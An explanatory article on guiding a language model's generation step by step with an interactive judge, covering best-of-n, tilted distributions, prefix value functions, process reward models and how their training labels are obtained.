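# Guiding a language model step by step with an interactive judge

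## How a judge can act before an answer is finished

An interactive judge is a model or program that scores a language model's text while it is still being written, so that the score can change what comes next. The usual alternative is to let the language model finish several answers and keep the one that scores best. Both methods improve the output by using extra computation when the language model runs, without changing its weights. Most of the experiments are on mathematics and code, where a program can check the result, or on the helpfulness and safety of chatbot replies.

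The generator is the language model that writes the text. Its judge has many names in the literature, including verifier, discriminator, reward model and value function, and may be a trained model, a prompted chatbot or an ordinary program such as a compiler. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) uses "AI judge" more narrowly, for a model that grades output against stated criteria, and treats fixed rules and reward models as separate.

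### One token at a time

A language model does not compose an answer whole. It takes the text so far, computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary (a token is a word or a piece of one), draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it and starts again. The loop ends, as Columbia University's *COMS 4705* lecture notes set out, when the model draws a special end-of-text token or the text reaches a length limit. The probability of a whole answer is therefore a product, with each token conditional on everything before it:

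P(x₁ … x_T) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(x_T | x₁ … x_{T−1})

Because the model draws each token at random, the same prompt yields different answers on different runs. An engineer can turn off the randomness by always taking the most likely token, but then every run gives the same answer and a judge has nothing to choose between.

The loop also never deletes a token. Each token the model draws joins the prefix, the part of the answer written so far, and influences every later draw. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, observed that a solution that veers off course soon becomes unrecoverable. Newer reasoning models often notice and correct a mistake, but they can do so only by adding more text.

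### Scoring finished answers

A reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. It is usually a language model with a different output layer. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the standard way to train one. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and training raises the score of the answer they preferred relative to the other. If the scores are r_A and r_B, the model's predicted probability that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)), so a lead of two points means about 88%. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so a score of 3 has no meaning on its own.

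When answers are either right or wrong, researchers more often train an outcome reward model. It learns from complete answers labelled by their final result and estimates the chance that an answer is correct. A process reward model (PRM) instead scores each step of a solution.

Best-of-n is the simplest way to use such a model. The generator writes n complete answers, the judge scores each, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. Cobbe and colleagues tested this on grade-school arithmetic, with 100 solutions per problem and generators of 6 and 175 billion parameters. They found that the judge helped about as much as making the generator 30 times larger.

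How large should n be? If a single answer is good with probability p and the draws are independent, the chance that at least one of n answers is good is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 0.10, ten answers include a correct one 65% of the time and twenty-five do so 93% of the time, but the judge still has to find it. *Foundations of the Scaling Law* (2026) uses the same p and assumes that the judge picks a correct answer 88% of the time when there is one. The judge then picks a correct answer 57% of the time from ten answers, and generating more answers can't raise that rate above 88%.

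Using the average p for a whole test set makes the formula overestimate the share of questions solved, because p differs from question to question. Suppose a generator always solves half the questions and never solves the rest. The average p is one half, so the formula gives 75% for two samples, but the true figure stays at 50% however many samples are drawn. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) treats the curve as an upper bound for the related reason that answers sharing a mistake add less than independent ones. When a test set has many very hard questions, the share left unsolved can fall so slowly that each halving multiplies the number of samples needed by a constant factor.

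There is also a limit on how far best-of-n can move the generator away from its habits. The judge can only return an answer that the generator has drawn, so no answer becomes more than n times as likely as before. A proof that the generator writes once in a million attempts will surface at most once in ten thousand with n = 100. The standard measure of the overall shift is the KL divergence: the average, over the answers that best-of-n returns, of the logarithm of how many times likelier each has become. The factor of n caps it at log n straight away. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved a slightly tighter cap:

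KL divergence ≤ log n − (n − 1)/n

With natural logarithms, the formula gives 1.40 for ten samples and 3.62 for a hundred. Earlier papers wrongly treated it as exact. Beirami and colleagues give the example of a generator that outputs 0 or 1 with equal probability and a reward that favours 1. As n grows, best-of-n soon returns 1 almost every time, and the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the formula's value keeps growing. For long texts, where any particular answer is very improbable, the formula is close to the true divergence unless n is enormous.

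A small shift is attractive because it suggests that the generator keeps most of its other abilities. But best-of-n wastes computation, since it fixes the number of answers in advance, whether the question is easy or hard. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-Of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) replaced the fixed number with a rule for when to stop generating answers, and matched the reward of best-of-n with 15 to 35% fewer answers. The generator still finished every answer it started, including any that had gone wrong in the first line.

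### Acting on the prefix

An interactive judge scores an answer while the generator is still writing it. The generator proposes a continuation, which may be a token, a line of code or a stage of a proof, and the judge scores it together with the text so far. The system then uses the score to change the proposal, the earlier text or the generator's instructions, or to decide whether to continue. If the scores change nothing until the answer is complete, the method is still best-of-n, even if the judge scores every step.

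| Action | Example |
|---|---|
| Reweight the next token | In a formal letter, "prefer" becomes likelier than "want" |
| Choose among steps | Of five candidate next lines in a proof, the highest-scoring one stays |
| Reject and resample | A line of algebra gets a low score, and the generator draws another |
| Go back | Line six contradicts line three, so the program deletes lines four to six and resumes |
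| Return written criticism | A compiler reports an undefined variable, and the generator rewrites the line with the report in view |
| Stop | A half-written answer scores far below its rivals, and the program abandons it |

Real systems combine these methods. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes one based on rejection. The generator draws a candidate step, and the judge gives it a score between 0 and 1, which is the probability of accepting it. A good step can therefore be accepted on the first draw, with little computation. After a rejection the generator draws again, up to a total of five candidates. If all five are rejected, the program picks one at random, favouring those with higher scores. Even at the mildest of the four guidance settings, this happened at about 46% of steps. The program writes five whole solutions this way and takes a majority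 vote on their final answers.

### A mistake in the first line

Take a problem of the grade-school kind. A bakery fills 3 trays with 12 rolls each, sells 20 rolls and packs the rest into bags of 4. How many bags does it fill? The answer is 4. Suppose the generator writes:

1. 3 × 12 = 32 rolls.
2. 32 − 20 = 12 rolls left.
3. 12 ÷ 4 = 3 bags.

Lines 2 and 3 contain no fresh error. They carry the first one forward faithfully, and the solution looks tidy.

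Best-of-n with n = 4 completes this solution and three others before the judge ranks them. If one of the others has 36 in its first line and finishes correctly, the judge has a fair chance of picking it. If all four went wrong at the start, the user gets the wrong answer that the judge finds most convincing.

An interactive judge scores "3 × 12 = 32" before the generator writes line 2. The score is low, so the generator draws the line again, gets 36, and goes on to 16 rolls and 4 bags. Suppose the generator gets the first line wrong half the time. The chance that four attempts all start wrong is 1/16, whether each attempt is a complete solution or only the first line. But four complete solutions take twelve lines, while redrawing the first line takes at most four and fewer than two on average, because the generator stops at the first correct line.

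This only works if the judge can tell 32 from 36. If it lets 32 through, every continuation builds on the error, and a later vote among them is worthless. Arithmetic is an easy case because the mistake is visible in the line itself. In harder problems, a line can be true without bringing the solution any closer. Fadeeva and colleagues point to generators that restate the question or list its constraints, steps that a judge of correctness scores highly. Many judges therefore estimate the value of a prefix, meaning the expected final reward if the generator continues from it.

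### Another meaning of the name

Some recent papers call a judge "interactive" when it collects evidence by operating the thing it is judging. In *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026), by Chi, Hsu and colleagues, an agent clicks through a finished web application to see whether it works. The judge in *Online Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) enters a simulation as one of the characters to put the agent under test into revealing situations. Such a judge may well send back a list of faults for the next version, but it cannot influence a version that the generator is still writing.

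### From rhyming couplets to process reward models

Researchers were steering generated text from outside the model before the present interest in reasoning. Around 2017 to 2019, several groups adjusted a generator's token probabilities with hand-built or learned scores, mostly to control topic and style. *GeDi* (2020) guided the generator with a second language model, trained partly as a classifier. These methods tended to judge whether the text so far had the desired property, whereas *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) predicts whether the finished text will have it. For each candidate next token, its classifier takes the prefix with that token added and estimates the probability that the completed text will be, for instance, formal. The program multiplies the token's original probability by this estimate, then rescales the results to sum to one.

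One test used poetry. Given the first line of a couplet from a Shakespeare sonnet, the generator had to supply a second line that rhymed, kept the metre and ended a sentence. GPT2-Medium, which has roughly 350 million parameters, never managed this unaided. With the classifiers it succeeded 44% of the time, compared with 21% for a version fine-tuned on similar text. The automatic checker was not very accurate, since it passed Shakespeare's own lines only 45% of the time. In one couplet, the line had to rhyme with "fear" on its tenth syllable. The guided generator wrote "pretty" first, which put "clear" on that syllable.

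That same year, by contrast, Cobbe and colleagues used a judge only to rank finished solutions. They had trained it to make a prediction after every token because this improved the final ranking, so it already produced scores for unfinished text. The names "outcome" and "process" reward model came into use in 2022. In 2023 *Let's Verify Step by Step*, by Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, described a process reward model trained on a large set of human labels. People labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions, with each solution's labels counting only up to its first mistake. The resulting judge, fine-tuned from GPT-4, selected correct solutions to 78.2% of a set of 500 competition problems. It used best-of-n, which chooses among finished solutions, so the most influential stepwise judge of the period was not yet interactive. Other researchers were by then using step scores during the writing,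 to rank candidate steps or to run a beam search, which extends several prefixes at once and keeps the best.

By 2025, researchers had turned to what happens when the judge is wrong. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, proved that small errors in a judge's scores can compound over a long text. They proposed a method that sometimes erases text it has already accepted, with probabilities that depend on both the judge and the generator.

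Results from 2026 are mixed. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) compared methods for making replies both helpful and harmless, and best-of-n did better than those that adjusted each token. Fadeeva and colleagues tested their rejection method on five sets of reasoning problems, with a generator of 1.5 billion parameters and a judge built from a 7-billion-parameter model. It averaged 63.1%, compared with 59.4% for a vote among 25 finished answers weighted by the judge's scores. The rejection method used about 15% more computation than the vote by their estimate, and a beam search that reached 60.7% used less than either.

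## What the judge must predict, and when this beats best-of-n

The kind of number a judge should assign to an unfinished answer depends on what the finished answers should look like. One possible aim is to find the single highest-scoring text. Most of the theory starts from a milder aim: making good answers more likely while staying close to what the generator would normally write.

### The tilted distribution

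The tilted distribution is the generator's own distribution over complete answers, reweighted so that answers with higher reward become more likely:

P*(answer) = P(answer) · w(answer) / Z

P is the generator's probability for the answer, and w is a weight that rises with the reward. Z is the average weight over everything the generator might write, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities sum to one.

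If answers are either right or wrong, the weight is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Tilting then removes the wrong answers and keeps the relative probabilities of the right ones. For example, a generator that writes one correct proof four times as often as another correct one still does so after tilting.

For graded rewards, the usual weight is e^(r/β), where r is the reward and β is a positive number. A smaller β means a greater guidance strength, so the judge's score has more influence relative to the generator's own probabilities. With β = 0.5, an answer with reward 1 gets about 7 times the weight of an answer with reward 0. With β = 0.1, it gets about 22,000 times the weight.

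The exponential is used because the tilted distribution maximizes the average reward minus a penalty of β for every unit of KL divergence from the original generator. Rohatgi and colleagues point out that developers often train chatbots towards this same objective.

### From whole answers to the next token

The tilted distribution is over complete answers, but a generator draws one token at a time. The value of a prefix connects the two. It is the average weight of the finished answer if the generator continues from that prefix. For right-or-wrong answers, this value is the expected reward, which is the chance that the answer ends up right. For graded rewards, it is the average of the weight e^(r/β), not of the reward r itself.

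Write V(p) for the value of a prefix p. The proof that values are enough for exact sampling takes three steps.

1. The tilted probability that an answer begins with p is the sum of P · w / Z over all answers that begin with p.
2. Each of those answers has probability P(p) times the probability of its continuation. Taking P(p) outside the sum leaves the average weight of the continuations, which is V(p). So P*(p) = P(p) · V(p) / Z.
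3. The same formula holds for p followed by a token t. Dividing the second formula by the first gives the probability of t once p is in place:

P*(t | p) = P(t | p) · V(p + t) / V(p)

V(p) is the same for every candidate token, so a program doesn't need to compute it separately. The program multiplies each token's probability by the value of the prefix that token would create, then rescales the products to sum to one. *FUDGE* used this rule in 2021, with a classifier's estimate in place of the exact value.

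The rule works for whole lines too. In the bakery problem, the generator wrote 36 or 32 in its first line with equal probability. Suppose it reaches the right answer 80% of the time after 36, and 5% of the time after 32, because it occasionally corrects the error. Multiplying each line's probability by its success rate gives 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.40 for 36 and 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025 for 32. After rescaling, the program writes 36 with probability 94% and 32 with probability 6%. These are also the shares of the two lines among the generator's solutions that end correctly.

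Multiplying the rule over every step of a complete answer shows that it is exact. Each intermediate value appears once in a numerator and once in a denominator, so these values cancel, leaving only the final weight and Z, as in the definition of the tilted distribution. With exact values, one pass through the text is therefore enough, and there is no need to generate extra answers and rank them.

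### Twenty tokens without a c

Rohatgi and colleagues use a toy generator that picks a, b or c with equal probability at every position. An answer is good if it contains no c.

A 20-token answer is good with probability (2/3)^20, or about 0.0003. A program that draws complete answers until one passes needs about 3,325 attempts on average, or about 66,500 tokens.

A perfect judge of prefixes gives value 0 to any prefix that contains a c. It gives a clean prefix with k tokens still to come the value (2/3)^k, whether its last token was a or b. The exact rule therefore keeps a and b equally likely and rules out c. The program proposes a token and draws again if the judge rejects it for being a c. The judge accepts two proposals in three, so each position takes 1.5 proposals on average and the whole answer takes about 30.

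Both methods produce the same distribution, in which every string of a's and b's is equally likely.

### When the saving is large

Two ratios explain the gap. Sequence-level coverage is the largest factor by which tilting raises the probability of any complete answer:

C_seq = max over answers of P*(answer) / P(answer)

Action-level coverage is the largest factor by which it raises the probability of any single next step, given the text so far:

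C_act = max over prefixes and steps of P*(step | prefix) / P(step | prefix)

In the example, C_seq is 3,325 and C_act is 1.5. By the exact rule, C_act is also the factor by which one step can multiply the value of the prefix, and *Reject, Resample, Repeat* (Golowich, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines it that way.

If we sample complete answers and accept them in proportion to their weights, the number of attempts needed grows with C_seq. If we do the same at each step, with exact values, the number of proposals grows with C_act times the number of steps. The ratio for a complete answer is the product of the ratios for its steps, so C_seq can be as large as C_act raised to the number of steps. In the worst case, sampling complete answers therefore takes a number of attempts that grows exponentially with the number of steps.

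The same comparison applies to best-of-n, which can make an answer at most n times more likely, so n must be at least C_seq to reproduce the tilted distribution. Rohatgi and colleagues proved that any method with access only to scores for complete answers, however it chooses among them, must in the worst case request a number of scores proportional to C_seq.

How often the judge acts also matters. Suppose that in the a/b/c example the judge evaluates the text only after each block of tokens, and that the model regenerates a rejected block from the start.

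| Tokens per block | Proposed blocks, on average | Tokens written, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 |
| 5 | 30 | 152 |
| 10 | 115 | 1,153 |
| 20 (whole answers) | 3,325 | 66,505 |

Judging every five tokens takes about as many calls to the judge as judging every token, because there are fewer blocks but each is harder to get right. If these calls use most of the compute, five-token blocks are about as efficient as single tokens. Doubling the block to ten tokens takes nearly four times as many calls.

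The saving is much smaller when the difficulty is concentrated in one step. For example, a 20-token answer might be good only if its last token is one the generator picks once in a thousand draws. C_act and C_seq are then both 1,000. With a judge of prefixes, the program doesn't have to rewrite the first 19 tokens, which cuts the text from about 20,000 tokens to about 1,020, but it still needs about a thousand draws of the last token. A proof that depends on one improbable idea is more like this case than the a/b/c example.

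C_act is also not always small in real text. It is a maximum, so one rare token can make it very large. Golowich and colleagues compared the text a 0.6-billion-parameter model writes under different prompts, and found the ratio too large to compute in practice. They used the average logarithm of the per-token ratio instead, which predicted how well guided sampling matched its target in their tests.

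### Whether a prefix can still be finished

In the a/b/c example the judge only has to spot a c, so a yes-or-no check might seem enough. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies such a check, using an idealised judge that accepts a prefix if some continuation would make it valid. When the only valid text is a string of 20 zeros and the generator picks 0 or 1 at random, sampling whole answers takes about 21 million tokens on average, compared with 40 when the generator uses the judge.

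The check finds a valid text, but it does not sample from the tilted distribution. Suppose the generator writes three digits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the string must contain at least one 0. Seven strings qualify, and each has probability 1/7 under the tilted distribution. The yes-or-no judge accepts any first two digits, since the last can still be 0. The generator starts with 11 a quarter of the time, and the judge then forces a final 0. The string 110 therefore has probability 1/4, and the other six have probability 1/8 each.

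With exact values, the program corrects this from the first digit. A string that starts with 0 is already safe, so its value is 1, while a string that starts with 1 has value 3/4. After rescaling, the program starts with 1 with probability 3/7. It then continues to 11 with probability 1/3, so it produces 110 with the required probability of 1/7.

In prose, the distortion shows up as strange wording. Rohatgi and colleagues asked a half-billion-parameter model for a one-sentence story without the letter e. Without guidance, it succeeded in 6 of 10,000 attempts. When they blocked every token containing an e, one of the resulting stories was about buying "two hamburgars". The check allowed "hamburg" because it contains no e, although the generator would nearly always put an e next. A judge that estimated value would have lowered the word's score before the generator was committed to it.

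Generation with a yes-or-no judge can also fail to produce any valid text. In another construction by Botta and colleagues, the generator picks every binary digit but the last at random. The last digit makes the number of 1s odd, except after one secret sequence, where it makes the number even. The task is to generate a string with an even number of 1s. Without a judge of prefixes, any method needs an average of at least 2^19 calls to the generator for a 20-digit string, more than half a million. The yes-or-no judge doesn't help, because every unfinished string has some completion with an even number of 1s, even though this generator would almost never write it. A judge of value accounts for what the generator would actually write, so it rejects the first digit that departs from the secret sequence, and about 39 proposals are enough.

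### Correctness, chances and progress

Researchers have trained judges to return three things about a step: whether it is correct, how likely the model is to reach a good answer after it, and how much the step changed that likelihood. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that some researchers use "process reward model" for a judge of correctness and others for a judge of future success.

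In the bakery problem, once "3 × 12 = 36 rolls" is in place, the generator has, say, an 80% chance of finishing correctly. This chance and those below are invented for illustration.

| Next line | Correct? | Chance of a right answer afterwards | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 − 20 = 16 rolls left | Yes | 95% | +15 points |
| Each tray holds 12 rolls | Yes | 80% | 0 |
| 36 ÷ 20 = 1.8 | Yes | 30% | −50 points |
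| 36 − 20 = 14 rolls left | No | 10% | −70 points |

The second line is true but useless, the kind of step that a judge of correctness scores highly. The third line is also true, but it leads the solution away from the question. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) makes this distinction in its labels. A prompted model, GPT-4.1-mini, reads solutions that reached the right answer and separately marks steps that make real progress, routine calculations, repetitions and needless retreats from correct work.

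Conversely, a flawed prefix may have a good chance of success, because the generator can recover from a wrong step or make a second error that cancels the first. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compares a judge trained on human labels of step correctness with one trained on labels derived from whether sampled continuations reached the right answer. The second judge, which predicts future success, did slightly better at choosing among eight solutions from a 7-billion-parameter generator, averaging 65.9% against 64.9% over seven benchmarks. The judge trained on human labels did much better at locating the first error in a solution, with 56.5 against 40.1 on a combined accuracy score, although it had seen less than a third as many examples.

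The one-point lead is weak evidence, since a plain majority vote scored 66.2% with no judge, but the difference in finding errors is too large to dismiss. A user who needs sound reasoning, not only a right answer, has good reason to want a judge of correctness.

For steering, the exact rule calls for future success. Correctness can still enter the calculation through the definition of the reward. Fadeeva and colleagues score a whole solution by multiplying the correctness scores of its steps. The value of a new prefix then splits into the score of the latest step and the expected score of everything after it, and the ideal probability of a step is proportional to

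generator's probability × correctness of the step × expected success of the rest

At high guidance strength, the program raises both judge scores to a power. With a 1.5-billion-parameter generator and a power of 5, average accuracy was 61.0% using the correctness score alone, 57.5% using the future success score alone, and 61.9% using both. With a power of 10, the figures were 61.8%, 62.4% and 63.1%. Using both scores was the most accurate at each power, while the better single score changed from correctness to future success.

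Ranking steps by progress instead of by chance of success can change their order only when they extend different prefixes, because steps from the same prefix start with the same chance. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, describe one step that lowers the chance of success by 5 points and another, from a less promising prefix, that raises it by 20. If the first goes from 60% to 55% and the second from 20% to 40%, a search that ranks by chance of success and can keep only one step will keep the harmful one. They therefore add a multiple of progress to the chance of success, so that the search also explores prefixes that are improving.

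They also measure progress by having a different model finish the answer. A weak generator fails from almost every prefix, so its chance of success barely changes and no step appears to matter. A very strong model has the reverse problem, because it succeeds even after a line that only restates the question. The useful model lies in between, and it can even be weaker than the generator, as long as its success depends on whether the step was good. This is sensible for search, but it gives up exact sampling, which requires the generator's own chance of success.

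### Sampling and maximising

A program that samples from the tilted distribution returns good answers in proportion to how likely the generator is to write them. A program that maximises looks for the one answer with the highest reward. When answers are either right or wrong and the values are exact, both programs always succeed if the generator can produce a right answer, and they differ only in how varied their answers are. With graded rewards, the sampling program can return an answer with a lower reward because the generator is more likely to write it.

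Rohatgi and colleagues give a case in which maximising at each step leads to a lower reward than sampling. The generator writes 20 random digits, each 0 or 1. If the first digit is 1, the reward is 1/512 whatever follows. If the first digit is 0, the reward is 1 when the last ten digits are all 0 and 0 otherwise, so it averages 1/1,024. A beam search that keeps up to 512 prefixes with the highest values discards every prefix that starts with 0 and ends with a reward of 1/512. A sampler that uses the same values, with the reward itself as the weight, starts with 0 one time in three. It then always reaches a reward of 1, so its average reward is about 1/3.

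The beam search fails because it maximises the average reward of a prefix's continuations. To find the best answer, it would need the highest reward reachable from each prefix, and then it could succeed even while keeping a single prefix. Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search*, propose using the expected best reward among N continuations of the prefix, which lies between the average and the maximum. The right prediction depends on how much computation is left. Suppose one prefix always leads to a reward of 0.6, and another leads to 1 a tenth of the time and 0.2 otherwise. The first has the higher average, 0.6 against 0.28, but with twenty continuations the expected best reward from the second is 0.90.

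More faithful sampling does not always improve accuracy on mathematics problems. Golowich and colleagues guided a generator of about 1 billion parameters with a 7-billion-parameter judge on ten competition problems, and varied how sharply the judge's scores separated good prefixes from bad. Sharper scores often moved the prefixes further from the tilted distribution but produced more correct answers. Golowich and colleagues suspect that sharp scores remove bad partial solutions more thoroughly but also lose some good ones. That loss doesn't matter to a student who needs one correct solution, but it does to someone who wants varied test cases for a program or stories that don't all sound alike.

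### Why the exact value is usually out of reach

Computing a value exactly means averaging over every possible continuation, which is impractical for most real goals. After one token of the a/b/c example, more than a billion continuations remain, and we can avoid listing them only because the rule is simple enough to give a formula. Golowich and colleagues describe another exception, in which the goal is to make a model given one prompt write as though it had been given a different one. The value of a prefix is then its probability under the second prompt divided by its probability under the first, which the model can compute directly.

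Sometimes judging prefixes perfectly is as hard as finding a good answer. Botta and colleagues consider a generator that picks items at random from a list of weights, where an answer is good if the chosen weights add up to a given total. Checking a finished answer only requires adding up its weights, but finding a good one is the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case in a reasonable time. A perfect judge of prefixes would let the generator find a good answer with about two proposals per item, so the judge would have to solve the knapsack problem itself.

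The obvious substitute is to estimate the value with rollouts, which are continuations sampled from the prefix to the end. Fadeeva and colleagues rejected using rollouts during generation because they took too much computation. With five candidates at each of eight steps and ten rollouts per candidate, one solution could require 400 continuations, and best-of-n could use much of that computation to write whole answers. Low values require even more rollouts. After the first good token of the a/b/c example, the chance of success is only about 1 in 2,200, so judging that one token would take thousands of rollouts and eliminate the saving in computation.

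An interactive judge is therefore worth using only if it can predict the value with less compute than finishing the answer many times would take. Developers usually train a model to make that prediction.

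## Building a judge that can read unfinished text

A trained judge can score every step of a solution in a single pass, but its training data is hard to get. A program can often check a finished answer against the known result, but a partial solution has no final answer to check, so developers have to get their labels some other way.

### Labels from people

Lightman and colleagues had people read solutions to competition problems line by line and mark each step positive, negative or neutral. Neutral steps were technically valid but misleading or unpromising, and labelling them separately let the researchers decide later how to treat them. Labelling stopped at the first wrong step, because finding it takes about as much work as deciding whether the whole solution is sound. The judge's training data therefore contains no labelled example of a solution that recovers from a mistake.

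Because this work is expensive, Lightman and colleagues chose carefully what to label. They favoured solutions that ended in a wrong answer but got a high score from their current judge, since the judge must have been mistaken about at least one step in each. To measure the benefit, they used a large judge in place of the human labellers and trained smaller judges on its labels. They estimated that this made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient as picking solutions at random.

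Training on human labels carried over well to new subjects. The largest judge picked one of 100 solutions to each of 234 recent exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Its picks were correct 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome reward model and 61.3% for a majority vote.

### Labels from rollouts

*Math-Shepherd* (2023) used no human labellers. The usual automatic method labels each prefix with the share of its rollouts that reach the known answer.

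Suppose the generator has written "3 × 12 = 36 rolls" in the bakery problem, and eight of ten continuations end with the right answer, 4 bags. If the judge predicts v for this prefix, its average squared error over the ten results is

0.8 · (1 − v)² + 0.2 · v² = (v − 0.8)² + 0.16

The error is smallest at v = 0.8, so training moves the prediction towards the share of successes. This works even with a single continuation per prefix, because the judge averages over many similar prefixes. A complete answer is already one continuation of each of its own prefixes, so the version of the method that needs the least compute labels every prefix with the answer's final result. This requires no extra rollouts, but the labels are much noisier. Even with ten rollouts, the observed share has a standard deviation of 13 percentage points if the true chance of success is 80%.

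For graded rewards, the target is the average of e^(r/β), which is very hard to estimate when guidance is strong. With β = 0.1, if one of ten continuations has reward 1 and the other nine have reward 0, the average is about 2,200, but a sample that misses the one with reward 1 gives an average of 1.

Many developers turn the share into a yes-or-no label. *Process Reward Model with Q-Value Rankings* (2024) describes a common rule, under which a step counts as correct if any of k continuations succeeds. The generator still recovers from the wrong line "3 × 12 = 32" 5% of the time, so this rule labels the line correct 40% of the time with ten continuations and 56% of the time with sixteen. Sampling more continuations therefore makes the label worse at catching errors, even though it makes the share more accurate.

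The labels also depend on which model writes the continuations. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) points out that rollouts overrate a wrong step when the model later corrects it. The higher rating is appropriate for a judge that predicts whether the same model will eventually succeed, but it is too high for a judge of correctness or for guiding a model that rarely corrects its mistakes.

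In the comparison of human and rollout labels described earlier, Zhang and colleagues also tried labels from a prompted model. They tested the 7-billion-parameter judges on ProcessBench, a set of solutions in which people have marked the first wrong step. The score is the harmonic mean of how often a judge finds the first error in a flawed solution and how often it accepts a correct one.

| Source of labels | Training examples | Grade-school problems | Olympiad-level problems (Omni-MATH) | Average of four sets |
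|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, eight per step | 860,000 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Prompted 72-billion-parameter model | 860,000 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| People | 264,000 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

The judge trained on rollout labels was the best on easy problems and the worst on hard ones, probably because the generator fails on hard problems even from good prefixes, so sound steps get low labels. This judge passed only 54% of the sound olympiad-level solutions, while the judge trained on human labels passed 86%.

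Zhang and colleagues also tried keeping only the solutions for which the rollouts and the prompted model agreed on the location of the first error. That left about 40% of the data, and a judge trained on it did about as well on ProcessBench as one trained on all of the prompted model's labels. These automatic rollout methods all need problems with known answers, as *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* notes, so they are hard to apply to essays or advice.

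### Reusing a judge of finished answers

Chatbot developers often already have a reward model for complete replies. The easiest way to get an interactive judge is to use that model on unfinished replies, but Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) proved in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that its training doesn't ensure that its scores for them are meaningful.

Training compares a reward model's scores for a preferred reply and a rejected one, and both replies are complete. A model that fits these comparisons perfectly would still do so whatever scores it gave to unfinished text. It could, for instance, give 0 to every unfinished reply, in which case the guidance would change nothing until the last token.

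A real network doesn't assign scores arbitrarily, though, and what it learned from whole replies may carry over to partial ones. Rashid and colleagues' experiments suggest that some of it does. When GPT2-large (about 0.8 billion parameters) summarized Reddit posts, the average reward was −0.11 without guidance, 1.57 with a reused reward model and 2.36 with a judge trained on prefixes. For dialogue with a 7-billion-parameter generator, the averages were −1.42, −0.97 and −0.88, in the same order. With standard errors of almost 0.2, the last two are too close to tell apart.

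To train the better judge, Rashid and colleagues cut the preferred and rejected replies to the same length and labeled the fragment from the preferred reply as better. An individual label can be absurd, since both replies may open with the same words. But with enough data, the difference between the model's scores for two fragments reflects the probability that the first comes from the preferred reply. The training started from an existing reward model and, for the summaries, took about two more hours on four graphics processors.

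This still isn't the value the exact rule needs, because it reflects how the replies in the preference data continued, and the generator might continue differently. Controlled Decoding, another method from 2024, trains its judge on the generator's own rollouts. This is closer to the theory but requires new rollouts and retraining for every new generator.

### A score for every next token

A judge that reads a prefix with one candidate token attached has to run once per candidate, so Rashid and colleagues scored only the ten most likely tokens at each position. This added 47% to the computation per token when the generator had 7 billion parameters and the judge was about a twentieth of its size, and 430% when the generator was GPT2-large and the judge was closer to it in size.

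A language model, by contrast, outputs a number for every token in its vocabulary in one run, and a reward model can have the same form. One way to get such a model is to fine-tune a generator on people's preferences and compare it with the original:

reward of token t after prefix p = β · log( P_tuned(t | p) / P(t | p) )

If the fine-tuning worked perfectly, P_tuned is the tilted distribution, and the ratio inside the logarithm equals V(p + t) / V(p), the factor by which the token changes the value of the prefix. The two models together then score every possible next token at once. This method is mainly useful when the two models are small and the generator is large, since otherwise one could generate text with the fine-tuned model directly. GenARM trains a reward model of this form for guiding other generators. The scores describe how the small model would continue, so they can mislead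 when the large one writes differently.

### Prompting a general-purpose judge

An existing model can judge which of two half-written solutions looks better without further training. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a benchmark called JETTS. The tests used ten judges with 7 to 70 billion parameters, all fine-tuned to evaluate text, and generators with 6.7 to 72 billion parameters. The prompt included a warning that the answer might be unfinished and an instruction to consider its "promise of leading to a correct final solution".

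The test was a beam search on mathematics and code, with each line counting as a step. The generator wrote ten candidate lines, and the judge ranked them and kept five. The generator then wrote two continuations for each of the five, and the process repeated for up to ten rounds. Most of the judges could only compare two texts at a time, so ranking ten candidates took 45 comparisons per round.

Zhou and colleagues scored each judge on a scale where 0 matches the generator's performance when it always picks the most likely token, and 1 matches perfect selection. The best judge, with 70 billion parameters, scored 0.138, and random choice scored −0.139. A process reward model with only 7 billion parameters scored 0.195. If the generator alone solved 60% of problems and perfect selection solved 80%, the best judge would solve about 63%, random choice 57% and the process reward model 64%. The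 judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters scored between −0.100 and 0.046, so most of them gained almost nothing despite using a great deal of computation.

The unfamiliar format explains only part of this. When Zhou and colleagues had the generator finish each candidate before the judge saw it, seven of the ten judges improved on mathematics and three got slightly worse. On code, five improved and five got worse. Judges that were good at ranking complete answers tended to improve, while weaker ones tended to do better with fragments, perhaps because the fragments gave them less to read.

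Grading each candidate takes far fewer calls than comparing candidates, since ten candidates need only ten calls. But in a separate test on complete answers, the judges graded too generously, and the most lenient gave all ten answers the same high mark, so its grades couldn't be used to choose between them.

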